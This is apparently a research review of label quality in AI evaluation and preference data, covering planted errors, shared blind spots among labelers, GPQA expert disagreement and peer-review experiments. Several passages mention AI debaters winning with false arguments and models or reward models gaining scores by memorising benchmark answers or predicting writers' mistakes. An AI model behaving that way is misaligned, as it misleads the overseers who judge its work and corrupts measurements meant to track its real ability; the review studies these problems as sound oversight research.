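A *planted error* is a known mistake that a developer puts into an output before giving it to reviewers. Which errors reviewers miss matters more than their overall catch rate for telling noise from blind spots. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of the planted errors. Three reviewers will together miss about 6% if their misses are independent, but 40%, the same as one reviewer, if they all miss the same errors.

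Making convincing errors on hard tasks takes expertise. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five collections of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, mostly with notes that locate or describe the flaw.

| Collection | Source of the flaws | Who or what checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA: 95 questions, mainly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 corrupted an expert's solution | The researchers reviewed and revised each one |
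| GPQA Diamond Plus: 191 graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them | Experts, most with PhDs, marked the first wrong step |
| Adversarial MedQA: 319 medical questions | GPT-4's own answers, about 80% of them wrong | Two clinicians per question |
| Python650: 648 programming problems | GPT-4 put a subtle bug into half of the programs | Test cases, then two programmers |
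| CELS: 113 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers | At least two specialists judged every sentence |

For GPQA Diamond Plus, the researchers asked for errors that could fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. They also wanted one clear first mistake, so that other experts would agree on where it was.

These notes let researchers check whether a reviewer found the actual flaw. A reviewer who rejects a flawed solution for a bad reason gets full credit in a simple count of correct verdicts. When Recchia and colleagues tested AI models on GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the flaw.

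The same notes are useful for studying debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Recchia and colleagues point out that judges could do worse on harder questions for two reasons. Judges might find the debates harder to follow and make unsystematic mistakes, or debaters might increasingly win with false arguments. Accuracy could be the same in both cases, but a researcher who knows where the flaws are can check whether the winning side relied on one.

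Expert annotations cannot reveal blind spots that the experts share. In CELS, a sentence counts as correct if no reviewer faulted it, so a flaw they all missed would appear in the dataset as sound reasoning. Adversarial MedQA has a similar gap. The clinicians could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, but on 97 of the 319 questions neither gave the answer in the key. If their disagreements with the key were independent, we would expect about 71 such questions, given how often each clinician disagreed with it. The excess could come from shared mistakes, errors in the key, or differences between British and American practice. Recchia and colleagues could not tell which, so they marked all 97 as unreliable and left them out of their evaluations. That was reasonable, but it removed the questions most likely to contain a blind spot common to clinicians.

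Planted errors can also change how people work. In a field experiment on a medical labeling platform, Epping and colleagues varied how common blast cells were among the test images, whose known answers the platform used to give workers feedback and scores. Blast cells always made up 20% of the unlabeled images, but workers missed fewer of them there when they made up half of the test images. A developer who plants many errors may therefore make reviewers more suspicious than usual, and overestimate how many errors they catch in normal work.

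### Compare with truth from another source

The most direct test compares the labels with an answer that does not depend on anyone's judgement of the item. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, and running a program shows whether it gives the right output. For a forecast, the developer can wait for the outcome. If most labelers are wrong on an item, and the group is large enough to rule out chance, the item is a blind spot.

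For Python650, Recchia and colleagues kept only bugs that made a program fail at least one of the benchmark's test cases. Two programmers then judged each program and supported their verdicts with their own test cases. On 32 of the 648 problems, they disagreed with each other or both contradicted the original assessment. If the original assessments were right, the programmers therefore shared a mistake on at most 5% of the problems. This is reassuring for short programs that people can run, but it does not carry over to work that reviewers can only read.

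Sometimes the independent source is another group of people. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compared crowdworkers' ratings of political statements with professional fact-checkers' verdicts, then examined 24 of the statements that the crowd misjudged most. Workers had rated thirteen of these as truer or falser than they were, often because they went by how plausible the statements sounded. The same labeling project produced both kinds of failure, since noisy responses explained almost all the errors in one batch of statements.

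Each source of truth has weaknesses. Test cases can miss a bug, a formal proof may establish a slightly different claim from the one intended, and later outcomes involve luck. If forecasters rightly give events an 80% chance, one in five won't happen, and every sensible forecaster will be wrong on the same ones. Luck may therefore explain some of the shared errors that Beaumaster and Schrater found. Even among the most accurate tenth of forecasters, groups of three were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. But luck does not readily explain why pairs of teammates, who could see one another's forecasts, were both wrong 15% more often than pairs from different teams.

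Selection is also a problem, because developers need human judgement most on tasks that have no such check, and labelers may fail differently on those tasks.

### Look for shared contradictions

One recent test finds some shared errors without reference answers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give two judges a claim and its complement, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Each judge considers the claims separately. A judge who accepts both must be wrong about the false one, so if both judges accept both claims, they share an error.

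There are two ways to accept a false claim. A judge can accept its complement as well, which is a contradiction, or reject the complement, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. The rate at which two judges accept the same false claim therefore splits up as follows:

shared false acceptances = both contradict themselves + one contradicts itself while the other flips + both flip

Only the first term can be measured without reference answers. It is called the *consistency floor* because the true rate of shared error cannot be lower. If two judges accept the same false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the floor is 6%. The other 4 pairs look the same as pairs that both judges got right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better lower bound is possible without further assumptions. Dawid–Skene estimates make such assumptions, and on film reviews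 they understated the shared error for most pairs of models.

The study tested 15 open-weight models from five families and calculated the floor on four datasets, which covered simple facts, reading comprehension, inference between sentences, and film reviews. The floor was above zero for most pairs of models. With the models' unadjusted yes-or-no outputs, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of shared false acceptances, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from a general tendency to answer yes. Raising the threshold for a "yes" to correct for this lowered the range to 30% to 78%.

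On the three harder datasets, with the same correction, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, but the floor alone could establish only 2% to 11%. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The probes were more accurate than the models' outputs but gave fewer contradictory verdicts, so the floor detected as little as 5% of their shared errors.

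The test works worst on consistent misconceptions, which are the errors that matter most here. People who believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania will accept that claim and reject its complement, so the floor for them is zero and the test cannot distinguish them from people who know the answer.

A positive floor does not prove a blind spot either, because chance alone can produce one. If two judges decide by coin toss, both will accept both claims in one pair out of sixteen, a floor of about 6% with no common cause. A developer should compare the floor with the rate that chance would produce, given how often each judge contradicts itself. The two claims in each pair must also contradict each other. On an ill-posed item, such as whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable, both claims may be defensible, in which case accepting both is not a mistake. Only the simple-fact dataset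 in the study used true logical negations. The models also answered without reasoning first, and they judged fixed statements. Shared errors may be more common when models judge each other's work.

### What each pattern of results suggests

No single test identifies all four causes of a bad label, but combining the tests' results narrows the possibilities. The table assumes that labelers choose between two options and that slips are scattered across labelers.

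| Test | Slips | Guesses | Blind spots | Ill-posed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Usually right the second time | Same answer half the time | Same wrong answer | Often the same answer, from a stable reading |
| Add labelers | Majority improves | Majority stays at chance | Majority gets worse | Vote finds the popular reading |
| More time or pay | Fewer errors | Little change | Usually little change | Disagreement remains |
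| Better tools or expertise | Little change | Fewer errors | Fewer errors, unless experts share them | Disagreement remains |
| Show the reference answer | Quick retraction | Acceptance without a reason | Defence, or retraction once a missing fact appears | Defence of another reading |
| Planted errors | Reviewers miss different ones | Reviewers flag sound work just as often | Reviewers miss the same ones | Reviewers dispute that it is an error |
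| Independent truth | Majority right | Votes split evenly | Majority wrong | No single truth to compare with |
| Claim and complement | Few shared contradictions | Shared contradictions at the chance rate | Often none, because judges flip together | Both claims may be defensible |

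## How often do labelers contradict themselves and each other?

Developers often report how often labelers agree on which of two AI answers is better. They rarely ask a labeler to judge the same pair twice, so there is much less evidence on how often labelers contradict themselves.

### Agreement between people

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that two of these labelers preferred the same answer 72.6% of the time on average. In a second group, which supplied no training data and took no screening test, labelers agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI also split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of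 the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy, so most of what they learned was common to the labelers.

Later figures range from just above chance to about 80%. In *TaP* (2025), people who compared 300 pairs of answers agreed close to 80% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), agreement among three raters who compared dementia-care dialogues fell in between, with a kappa of 0.52.

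Agreement also depends on how ties are treated. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) had two people compare each of 175 pairs of conversations. They agreed 47.4% of the time when a tie counted as an answer, and 65.1% when both picked a side. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When two people both picked a side, their kappa averaged a fairly good 0.68. Many disagreements in preference data are therefore about whether a difference is big enough to justify picking a side.

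*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons, but the researchers calculated it after filtering the data. Three to five people judged each comparison on a six-point scale. The researchers kept the three judgements closest to one another, then dropped comparisons on which even those three differed widely. Filtering like this can produce agreement even when people choose at random. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three of them always match, so keeping the best-matching three gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer3's finer scale, but *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a weighted kappa of only 0.389 in the unfiltered scores for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series.

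### Agreement with oneself

Studies rarely ask labelers to judge the same pair of answers twice, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested its ten participants after three days. Each participant compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. In the retest, participants preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Preferences that were initially strong ("much better") held in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%), while slight ones held in 17 of 29 (58.6%).

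A labeler who picks their usual side 80% of the time on every pair will repeat 68% of their choices, because they will pick that side twice on 64% of pairs and the other side twice on 4%. (The arithmetic is the same for two labelers who agree on 68% of items.) In that case, one label in five goes against the labeler's own usual preference. But other explanations fit the figure equally well. For example, a labeler who has a fixed view on 36% of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest will also repeat 68% of their choices. Asking each labeler several times would separate the two cases, since the first has a preference on every pair and the second has none on most pairs.

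The sample is very small, with 75 comparisons from only ten people. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 77% if we treat the comparisons as independent, and it should be wider because each person made several. Even the narrower interval means the 80% in the calculation could be anything from about 69% to 87%. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a move from a preference to a tie seems to count as a change, so some of the 24 changes may not be reversals. But the researchers had picked pairs in which the two answers differed substantially, which should have made the choice easier than usual.

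Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that labels used in reinforcement learning from human feedback often record no genuine preference. They looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets with scores out of 100: PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful a prompt was. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times, and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

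These rates overstate how often people contradict themselves, because similar prompts are not always the same item. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical replies, and different replies may deserve different scores. The PluriHarms figure rests on seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people, and for four of those pairs the researchers expected one prompt to score as more harmful. People still often contradicted themselves on the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, where 29% gave scores more than 15 points apart and 17% more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

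Inconsistency is typical of labelers, so a developer could not solve the problem by dismissing a few people. The median labeler was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. (The PRISM figure appears to come from a much larger pool of pairs than the 683 above, which would explain why it is so much higher than 20%.) Inconsistency in PluriHarms varied smoothly across labelers, with no separate cluster of bad ones, and traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted it.

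The evidence on the spread of inconsistency is less direct than the evidence from the pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's scores varied within a topic, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's scores. Prompts on one topic can differ in how harmful they are, so a labeler who distinguishes carefully between them may look less consistent than one who gives them all the same high harm score. This might help explain why the less consistent half of labelers gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. The researchers took that gap as a sign that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency.

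### Comparing the two figures

Retest consistency and agreement become more informative together. Suppose a labeler chooses answer A over answer B with probability *q*. Asked twice, with no memory of the first time, they make the same choice with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If every labeler has the same *q*, two different people agree exactly as often as one person agrees with themselves. If *q* differs between people, retest consistency is higher, and on any item

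retest consistency − agreement = 2 × variance of *q* between labelers

If every labeler chooses between two answers by tossing a coin, retest consistency and agreement are both 50%. If half the labelers choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose B 90% of the time, agreement is still 50%, but retest consistency is 82%. In the second case, the 32-point gap comes from stable differences between labelers, and only the remaining 18 points, from 82% to 100%, come from individual labelers changing their answers.

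This subtraction works only if both figures come from the same items. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while participants in the memory study agreed with themselves only 68% of the time. Labelers who judge independently can't agree with one another more often than with themselves on the same task, except by chance, so the two sets of comparisons must have differed in difficulty. The memory study can't be used to measure agreement between participants, because each participant judged answers to their own queries.

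But a retest rate does limit how often labelers can agree with each other. If labelers repeat their own choices 68% of the time, two people with identical tastes will also agree only 68% of the time. If they agreed 65% of the time, almost all of their disagreement would come from wavering, though it might look like a deep difference in taste.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people who rated how similar two answers were stayed close to their own earlier scores but often disagreed with one another, which suggests stable differences between people. They disagreed more about similarity in meaning (an alpha of 0.33) than in form (0.61). This pattern may not hold for preferences, because people may find it easier to judge consistently how alike two texts are than which one they would rather receive.

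### How much of the disagreement is legitimate?

Many researchers object to treating disagreement as noise. Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people had compared the same answers. Labelers preferred opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. They then read samples of the disagreements and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A disagreement could have several causes, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

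| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on gold and silver necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat for a beginner or an expert | 10% | 10% |
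| Safety | Whether to describe physical punishment for pets | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the AI's abilities | Attempt a garbled sum or decline | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | A game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Explain the objection or apologise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | A flawed method in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from labeling errors. Their table shows that the answers differed in ways people could disagree about, but it is less clear whether those differences explain why they disagreed. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader who looks for a reason will usually find one. It would help to know how often the same features appear in pairs on which labelers agreed. The labelers also didn't judge the same pairs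 a second time. A person who really prefers short answers should choose the short one again a week later, but someone who was wavering between brevity and detail might not, and the table would list both under "length".

People's explanations of their choices are also weak evidence that their preferences are stable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare AI answers and justify their choices. On one trial in five, the justification page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and many defended the answer they had rejected. One praised a garbled text about Lucifer and the planet Venus for its "specific and accurate information". Because the page showed only one answer, the experiment tested whether people remembered their choice, not whether they would make it again. Still, if people can give sensible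 reasons for a preference they never expressed, a sensible reason does not prove that a preference is stable.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a different case for legitimate disagreement, arguing that forcing people to pick one winner hides that several answers may be acceptable. For example, one person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, while another may say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. For each of 107 prompts, mostly on sensitive local topics, the researchers asked three people from a group of 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three AI answers separately. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one answer.

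The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. By a stricter measure, all three people accepted at least two answers on 21.5% of prompts, against about 18% expected by chance. We therefore cannot tell from these numbers whether participants recognised several good answers or were lenient, though their written reasons suggest at least some of the former. The argument about forced choice does not depend on the 79%, because when two answers are equally acceptable, the question of which is better has no right answer, and labelers who split over it have made no mistake.

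### How much is left for noise?

Much of the disagreement on close comparisons is probably noise. The retest suggests that people often reverse themselves, and the studies that allowed ties show that many labelers see little difference between the options. Even data collected to study legitimate variation contain mistakes. In the experiment by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators rejected some of their own explanations on review.

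In the study of paired conversations, two people who both picked a side agreed 65.1% of the time. At that rate, even a judge who always chose the more popular side would match individual people at most about 77% of the time. The two AI judges in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* matched them 76.3% of the time on average. With so few comparisons, these figures could be off by several points, but they suggest that people's choices vary around a common view and that the AI judges mostly share it. Averaging people's choices would remove that variation, whether it comes from people being inconsistent or from differences in taste, but it would not show whether the common view is right, since people and AI judges might both favour longer answers.

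These findings may not carry over to hard questions with right answers. Consistent labels are reliable evidence of a labeler's taste, such as a preference for short answers, but a labeler who consistently accepts a flawed proof is still wrong. Difficulty could also raise or lower retest consistency. Labelers who can't follow a proof might guess, which would lower it, or rely on a cue such as a neat layout, which would raise it.

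Studies that start from disagreements will also miss shared blind spots. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sampled, but the sample leaves out pairs where every labeler missed the error. Labelers disagree about an error only if at least one of them notices it or takes it more seriously than the others do.

Filtering out disagreements can remove correct judgements. In HelpSteer3, specialists judged the science and programming comparisons, with kappas of 0.894 and 0.897, almost the same as the 0.896 for general questions. But Wang and colleagues had already removed the comparisons with the widest disagreements, partly because some labelers might have missed something important. If four labelers overlook a bug and the fifth finds it, this procedure discards the fifth labeler's judgement and keeps three of the others.

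## When experts disagree on a hard question, who is wrong?

When two experts answer a well-posed science question differently, their disagreement alone does not show who is wrong. GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a useful case because its makers had other experts answer each question and then read those experts' comments on their mistakes.

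### How experts checked GPQA's questions

A specialist wrote each question and recorded one of four options as the reference answer. Another expert in the field then tried to answer it, and after one round of revision, a third expert answered it too. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and a rough breakdown by one of GPQA's authors allows 15 minutes for each expert check. Non-experts averaged more than 35 minutes per question, partly because they could earn large bonuses for correct answers. Some of the experts' errors may therefore have come from haste.

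Across the complete set, the experts matched the reference answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the mismatches, they said or described how they had made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement gives

65% + (0.25 × 35%) = 73.75%, or about 74%

GPQA treats the remaining 26% as an upper bound on the share of flawed questions, meaning ones that are ill-posed or have a wrong reference answer. The true share is probably lower. Even specialists in the same subfield know different things, so some of those mismatches must be mistakes that the expert did not recognise.

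But 26% is not a strict maximum, because an expert can also match the reference answer to a flawed question. Let *f* be the share of flawed questions, *e* the chance that an expert gets a sound question wrong without admitting it, and *m* the chance that an expert picks the reference answer to a flawed question. Then

0.26 = *f*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *f*)*e*

Solving the equation for one of these three quantities requires assuming the other two. The table shows the share of flawed questions under different assumptions.

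| Unadmitted errors on sound questions (*e*) | Experts never match a flawed question's reference answer (*m* = 0) | Experts match it as often as a guesser would (*m* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 35% |
| 10% | 18% | 25% |
| 20% | 8% | 11% |

Experts admitted to mistakes in about 9% of all their answers. If they also made a similar number of unnoticed mistakes on sound questions, between 18% and 23% of the questions were flawed, depending on *m*.

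An expert's admission of a mistake does not prove that the question was sound. The first expert to check one question about quantum computing admitted a careless mistake and added that they liked the question a lot. The second expert noticed that it misused a technical term, and GPQA's author later acknowledged that it also had a wrong coefficient. The reference answer still held because an expert could reach it by ruling out the other options. The first expert was right to retract but had missed both errors.

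### Why two experts can match a wrong answer

Developers mostly test models on GPQA's "diamond" set of 198 questions. This set includes a question only if both experts matched the reference answer, or if one matched it and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Agreement on the diamond set is therefore 100% by construction, if we count admitted mistakes as agreement. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that PhD experts score 65% on these 198 questions, but that figure is for the complete set, before any filtering.

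Two experts can still both agree with a wrong reference answer. They may have learned the same misconception as the writer, or ruled out the same three options for bad reasons. The filter works less well the more often this happens.

Suppose one reference answer in five is wrong, and experts match the reference answer 65% of the time overall. If they match the wrong ones only as often as guessing would (25%), they must match the right ones 75% of the time. A filter that requires two independent matches then keeps 56% of the questions with right reference answers and 6% of those with wrong ones. This cuts the share of questions with wrong reference answers from 20% to less than 3%.

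Now suppose that experts often share the writers' misconceptions and match the wrong reference answers 75% of the time. They must then match the right ones only 62.5% of the time. Requiring two experts to match keeps 39% of the questions with right reference answers and 56% of those with wrong ones, so the share of wrong reference answers rises from 20% to about 26%. This case is extreme, but it shows that filtering by agreement can make errors from shared blind spots a larger share of the data, even as it removes noise.

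GPQA estimates that between 74% and 100% of its diamond questions are objectively correct and guesses, on intuition, that the share is close to the top of that range. The example above shows that even 74% is not a guaranteed minimum. GPQA suggests having the writer and both experts discuss each question as a check. This would expose people who had reached the same answer by different routes, but not a misconception that all three shared.

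### What does it mean to score higher than experts agree?

GPQA's author proposes treating the rate of expert agreement, 74% on the complete set, as a ceiling. Gains up to that score would show better knowledge and reasoning, assuming that models learn to answer the sound questions first. Above it, the author argues, models would increasingly gain marks by predicting the question writers' mistakes. This is possible because many mistakes, such as obvious typos and common misconceptions, are predictable.

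The 74% ceiling applies to the complete set, and the author considers scores above that on the diamond set meaningful. Models now score far higher on the diamond set. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, so it misses the reference answer on about seven questions. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark (*GPQA Diamond*), and Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls it "clearly saturated".

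A model could score above the 74% ceiling by predicting mistakes, by knowing more than the checking expert, or by having seen the answers during training. Knowing more would help because the 26% of unresolved mismatches includes questions on which the writer was right and the checking expert was wrong. Telling these explanations apart takes evidence beyond the score.

One way to find out who is wrong is to score the model separately on the questions experts disputed, then settle as many of them as possible by calculation, simulation or published measurement. If most of the reference answers prove correct, a model that matched them was right where some experts were wrong. The questions to settle first are those where both experts chose the same alternative to the reference answer.

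A more direct test uses questions whose reference answers are known to be wrong. A model loses marks on these questions by answering correctly, and gains marks by predicting the writers' mistakes or repeating memorised answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* examined benchmarks of preferences between AI responses and found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels the study had flagged as probably wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. The researchers suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had tuned it too closely to them, but could not tell which. On factual multiple-choice questions, reward models showed no unusual tendency to agree with flagged labels.

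The same study compared the answers of 114 models of varying ability on 165 diamond questions. For each question, it tested whether the answers better fit a pattern of stronger models choosing the reference answer more often or less often. Stronger models chose the reference answer less often on six questions. Those reference answers may be wrong, or the questions may contain a wrong option that capable models tend to choose while weaker ones guess. The researchers note that the models' answers cannot distinguish these cases. More than six reference answers could be wrong, because the method would miss any wrong answer that strong models also choose.

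Still, most of the diamond set's reference answers are probably right. If 26% of them were wrong, GPT-6 Astra could score 96.3% only by giving the same wrong answer on at least 86% of those questions. That would require leaked answers or a model that shared almost all of the writers' misconceptions. But the filter removed the questions on which the experts never resolved their disagreement, so high scores on the diamond set cannot show who was right about those.

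### When two committees judge the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent a sample of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Each committee had at least three reviewers and an area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews. Of the 166 papers that both committees finished judging, both accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

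*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version of the experiment from 2021, in which the committees did not know that anyone else was judging their papers. They disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), compared with 35.1% if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the 23.0% figure counts these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

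The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. If the conference had accepted only papers picked for a talk or a special mention, one committee would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with only three in common. They would still have agreed on 94% of all papers, because both would have rejected nearly everything.

Roughly a third to a half of the splits look like near-ties, which a small amount of noise could tip either way. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that could move up or down. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted splits that such a move would have resolved as agreements, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. They also showed chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had split, and received feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48% of responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the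 chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7%, the chair said the other committee was right.

Chairs conceded less often than GPQA's experts, but the two rates are hard to compare. GPQA's experts saw a specific answer that could reveal a specific mistake, while chairs saw another set of opinions on whether a paper was good enough. The chairs who replied may also have been unusually diligent, and so more often right.

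Beygelzimer and colleagues found that when the committees disagreed, one had sometimes made a clear mistake by missing an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the other committee had found a fatal flaw in each. The experiment could not detect flaws that both committees missed.

To find out how much of the disagreement came from individual reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence modelled the 2014 reviewers' scores, which ran from 1 to 10:

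score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own view of this paper

The three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After the chairs corrected for leniency, about half of the remaining variance was the reviewer's own view of the paper. That view could reflect a lasting standard, such as valuing theory over experiments, or a slip or passing mood. No reviewer unknowingly scored the same paper twice, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

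Averaging several reviewers' scores should have removed more of this variation than it did. According to the model, the average scores of two committees with three reviewers each should have a correlation of

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare it with 0.50, but that is the model's prediction for two individual reviewers. Reviewers may influence one another when they discuss a paper, which could explain the gap. The model would then count an opinion shared within one committee as part of the paper's quality, even though another committee might not share it. In 2021, the correlation between committees was 0.575 before the discussion period and 0.586 at the end, so discussion barely increased agreement between committees.

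Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees would agree perfectly if both simply chose the papers with the most references, so they also compared reviewers' scores with an independent measure, citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, standard error 0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Reviewers may therefore have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones, although citations measure influence and not whether a proof is correct.

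### When two physicians judge the same answer

HealthBench is OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations for testing AI systems. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation and an AI response, then decided whether the response met a given criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 distinct cases, 94% of which were judged by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

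The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about as low as it is for the NeurIPS committees.

| | Items | Disagreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 166 papers | 25.9% | 37.5% | 0.31 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 882 papers | 23.0% | 35.1% | 0.34 |
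| HealthBench | 29,511 cases | 22.5% | 35.4% | 0.36 |

Little of the physicians' disagreement came from some being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variance in judgements to the physician and 15.8% to the criterion, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer would gain almost nothing by dismissing the harshest and most lenient graders.

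Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the unexplained 81.8% as noise, from physicians reacting differently to particular cases and from individual physicians changing their judgement between occasions. This overstates the noise because their model does not allow for real differences between cases. Some responses meet a criterion and others do not, and variation is not noise when both physicians recognise that difference. We can instead estimate the noise from the disagreement rate. With two judges, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement between physicians on the same case therefore makes up roughly 60% of the total variance, including the small part due to differences in how strict the physicians are.

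Missing information explains some of this disagreement. Physicians had separately labeled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Disagreement was 28.0% where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Some items in the first group were probably ill-posed, and two physicians could reach different verdicts by filling the gap differently. Where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, disagreement was 13.4%, almost the same as with none. Physicians can apparently agree on how an AI system should handle an unsettled medical question. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has some other cause.

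The remaining disagreement could be noise or differing standards. One physician might always expect a response about chest pain to recommend emergency care, while another might accept advice to see a doctor soon. Or both might waver over a borderline response. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data fit either explanation.

Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. On atypical biopsies, which fall between benign and cancerous, they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. From this, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of HealthBench's unexplained variance. Since only part of that variance is disagreement, this would be roughly 30% to 55% of the disagreement. The estimate is speculative because grading an AI response is very different from reading a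 biopsy. Borgohain and Mariathas consider retesting HealthBench's own physicians the most important next step.

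## How often are the experts' own reference answers wrong?

When a reference answer is wrong, a model can lose a mark for answering correctly, and this matters more as models improve. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 reference answers are wrong, and a model correctly answers 95% of the other 90 questions. It loses about 4.5 marks through its own mistakes and up to 10 because of wrong reference answers. To find out how common these errors are, several teams have asked experts to recheck benchmark questions, especially those that strong models appeared to get wrong.

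### Six physics benchmarks

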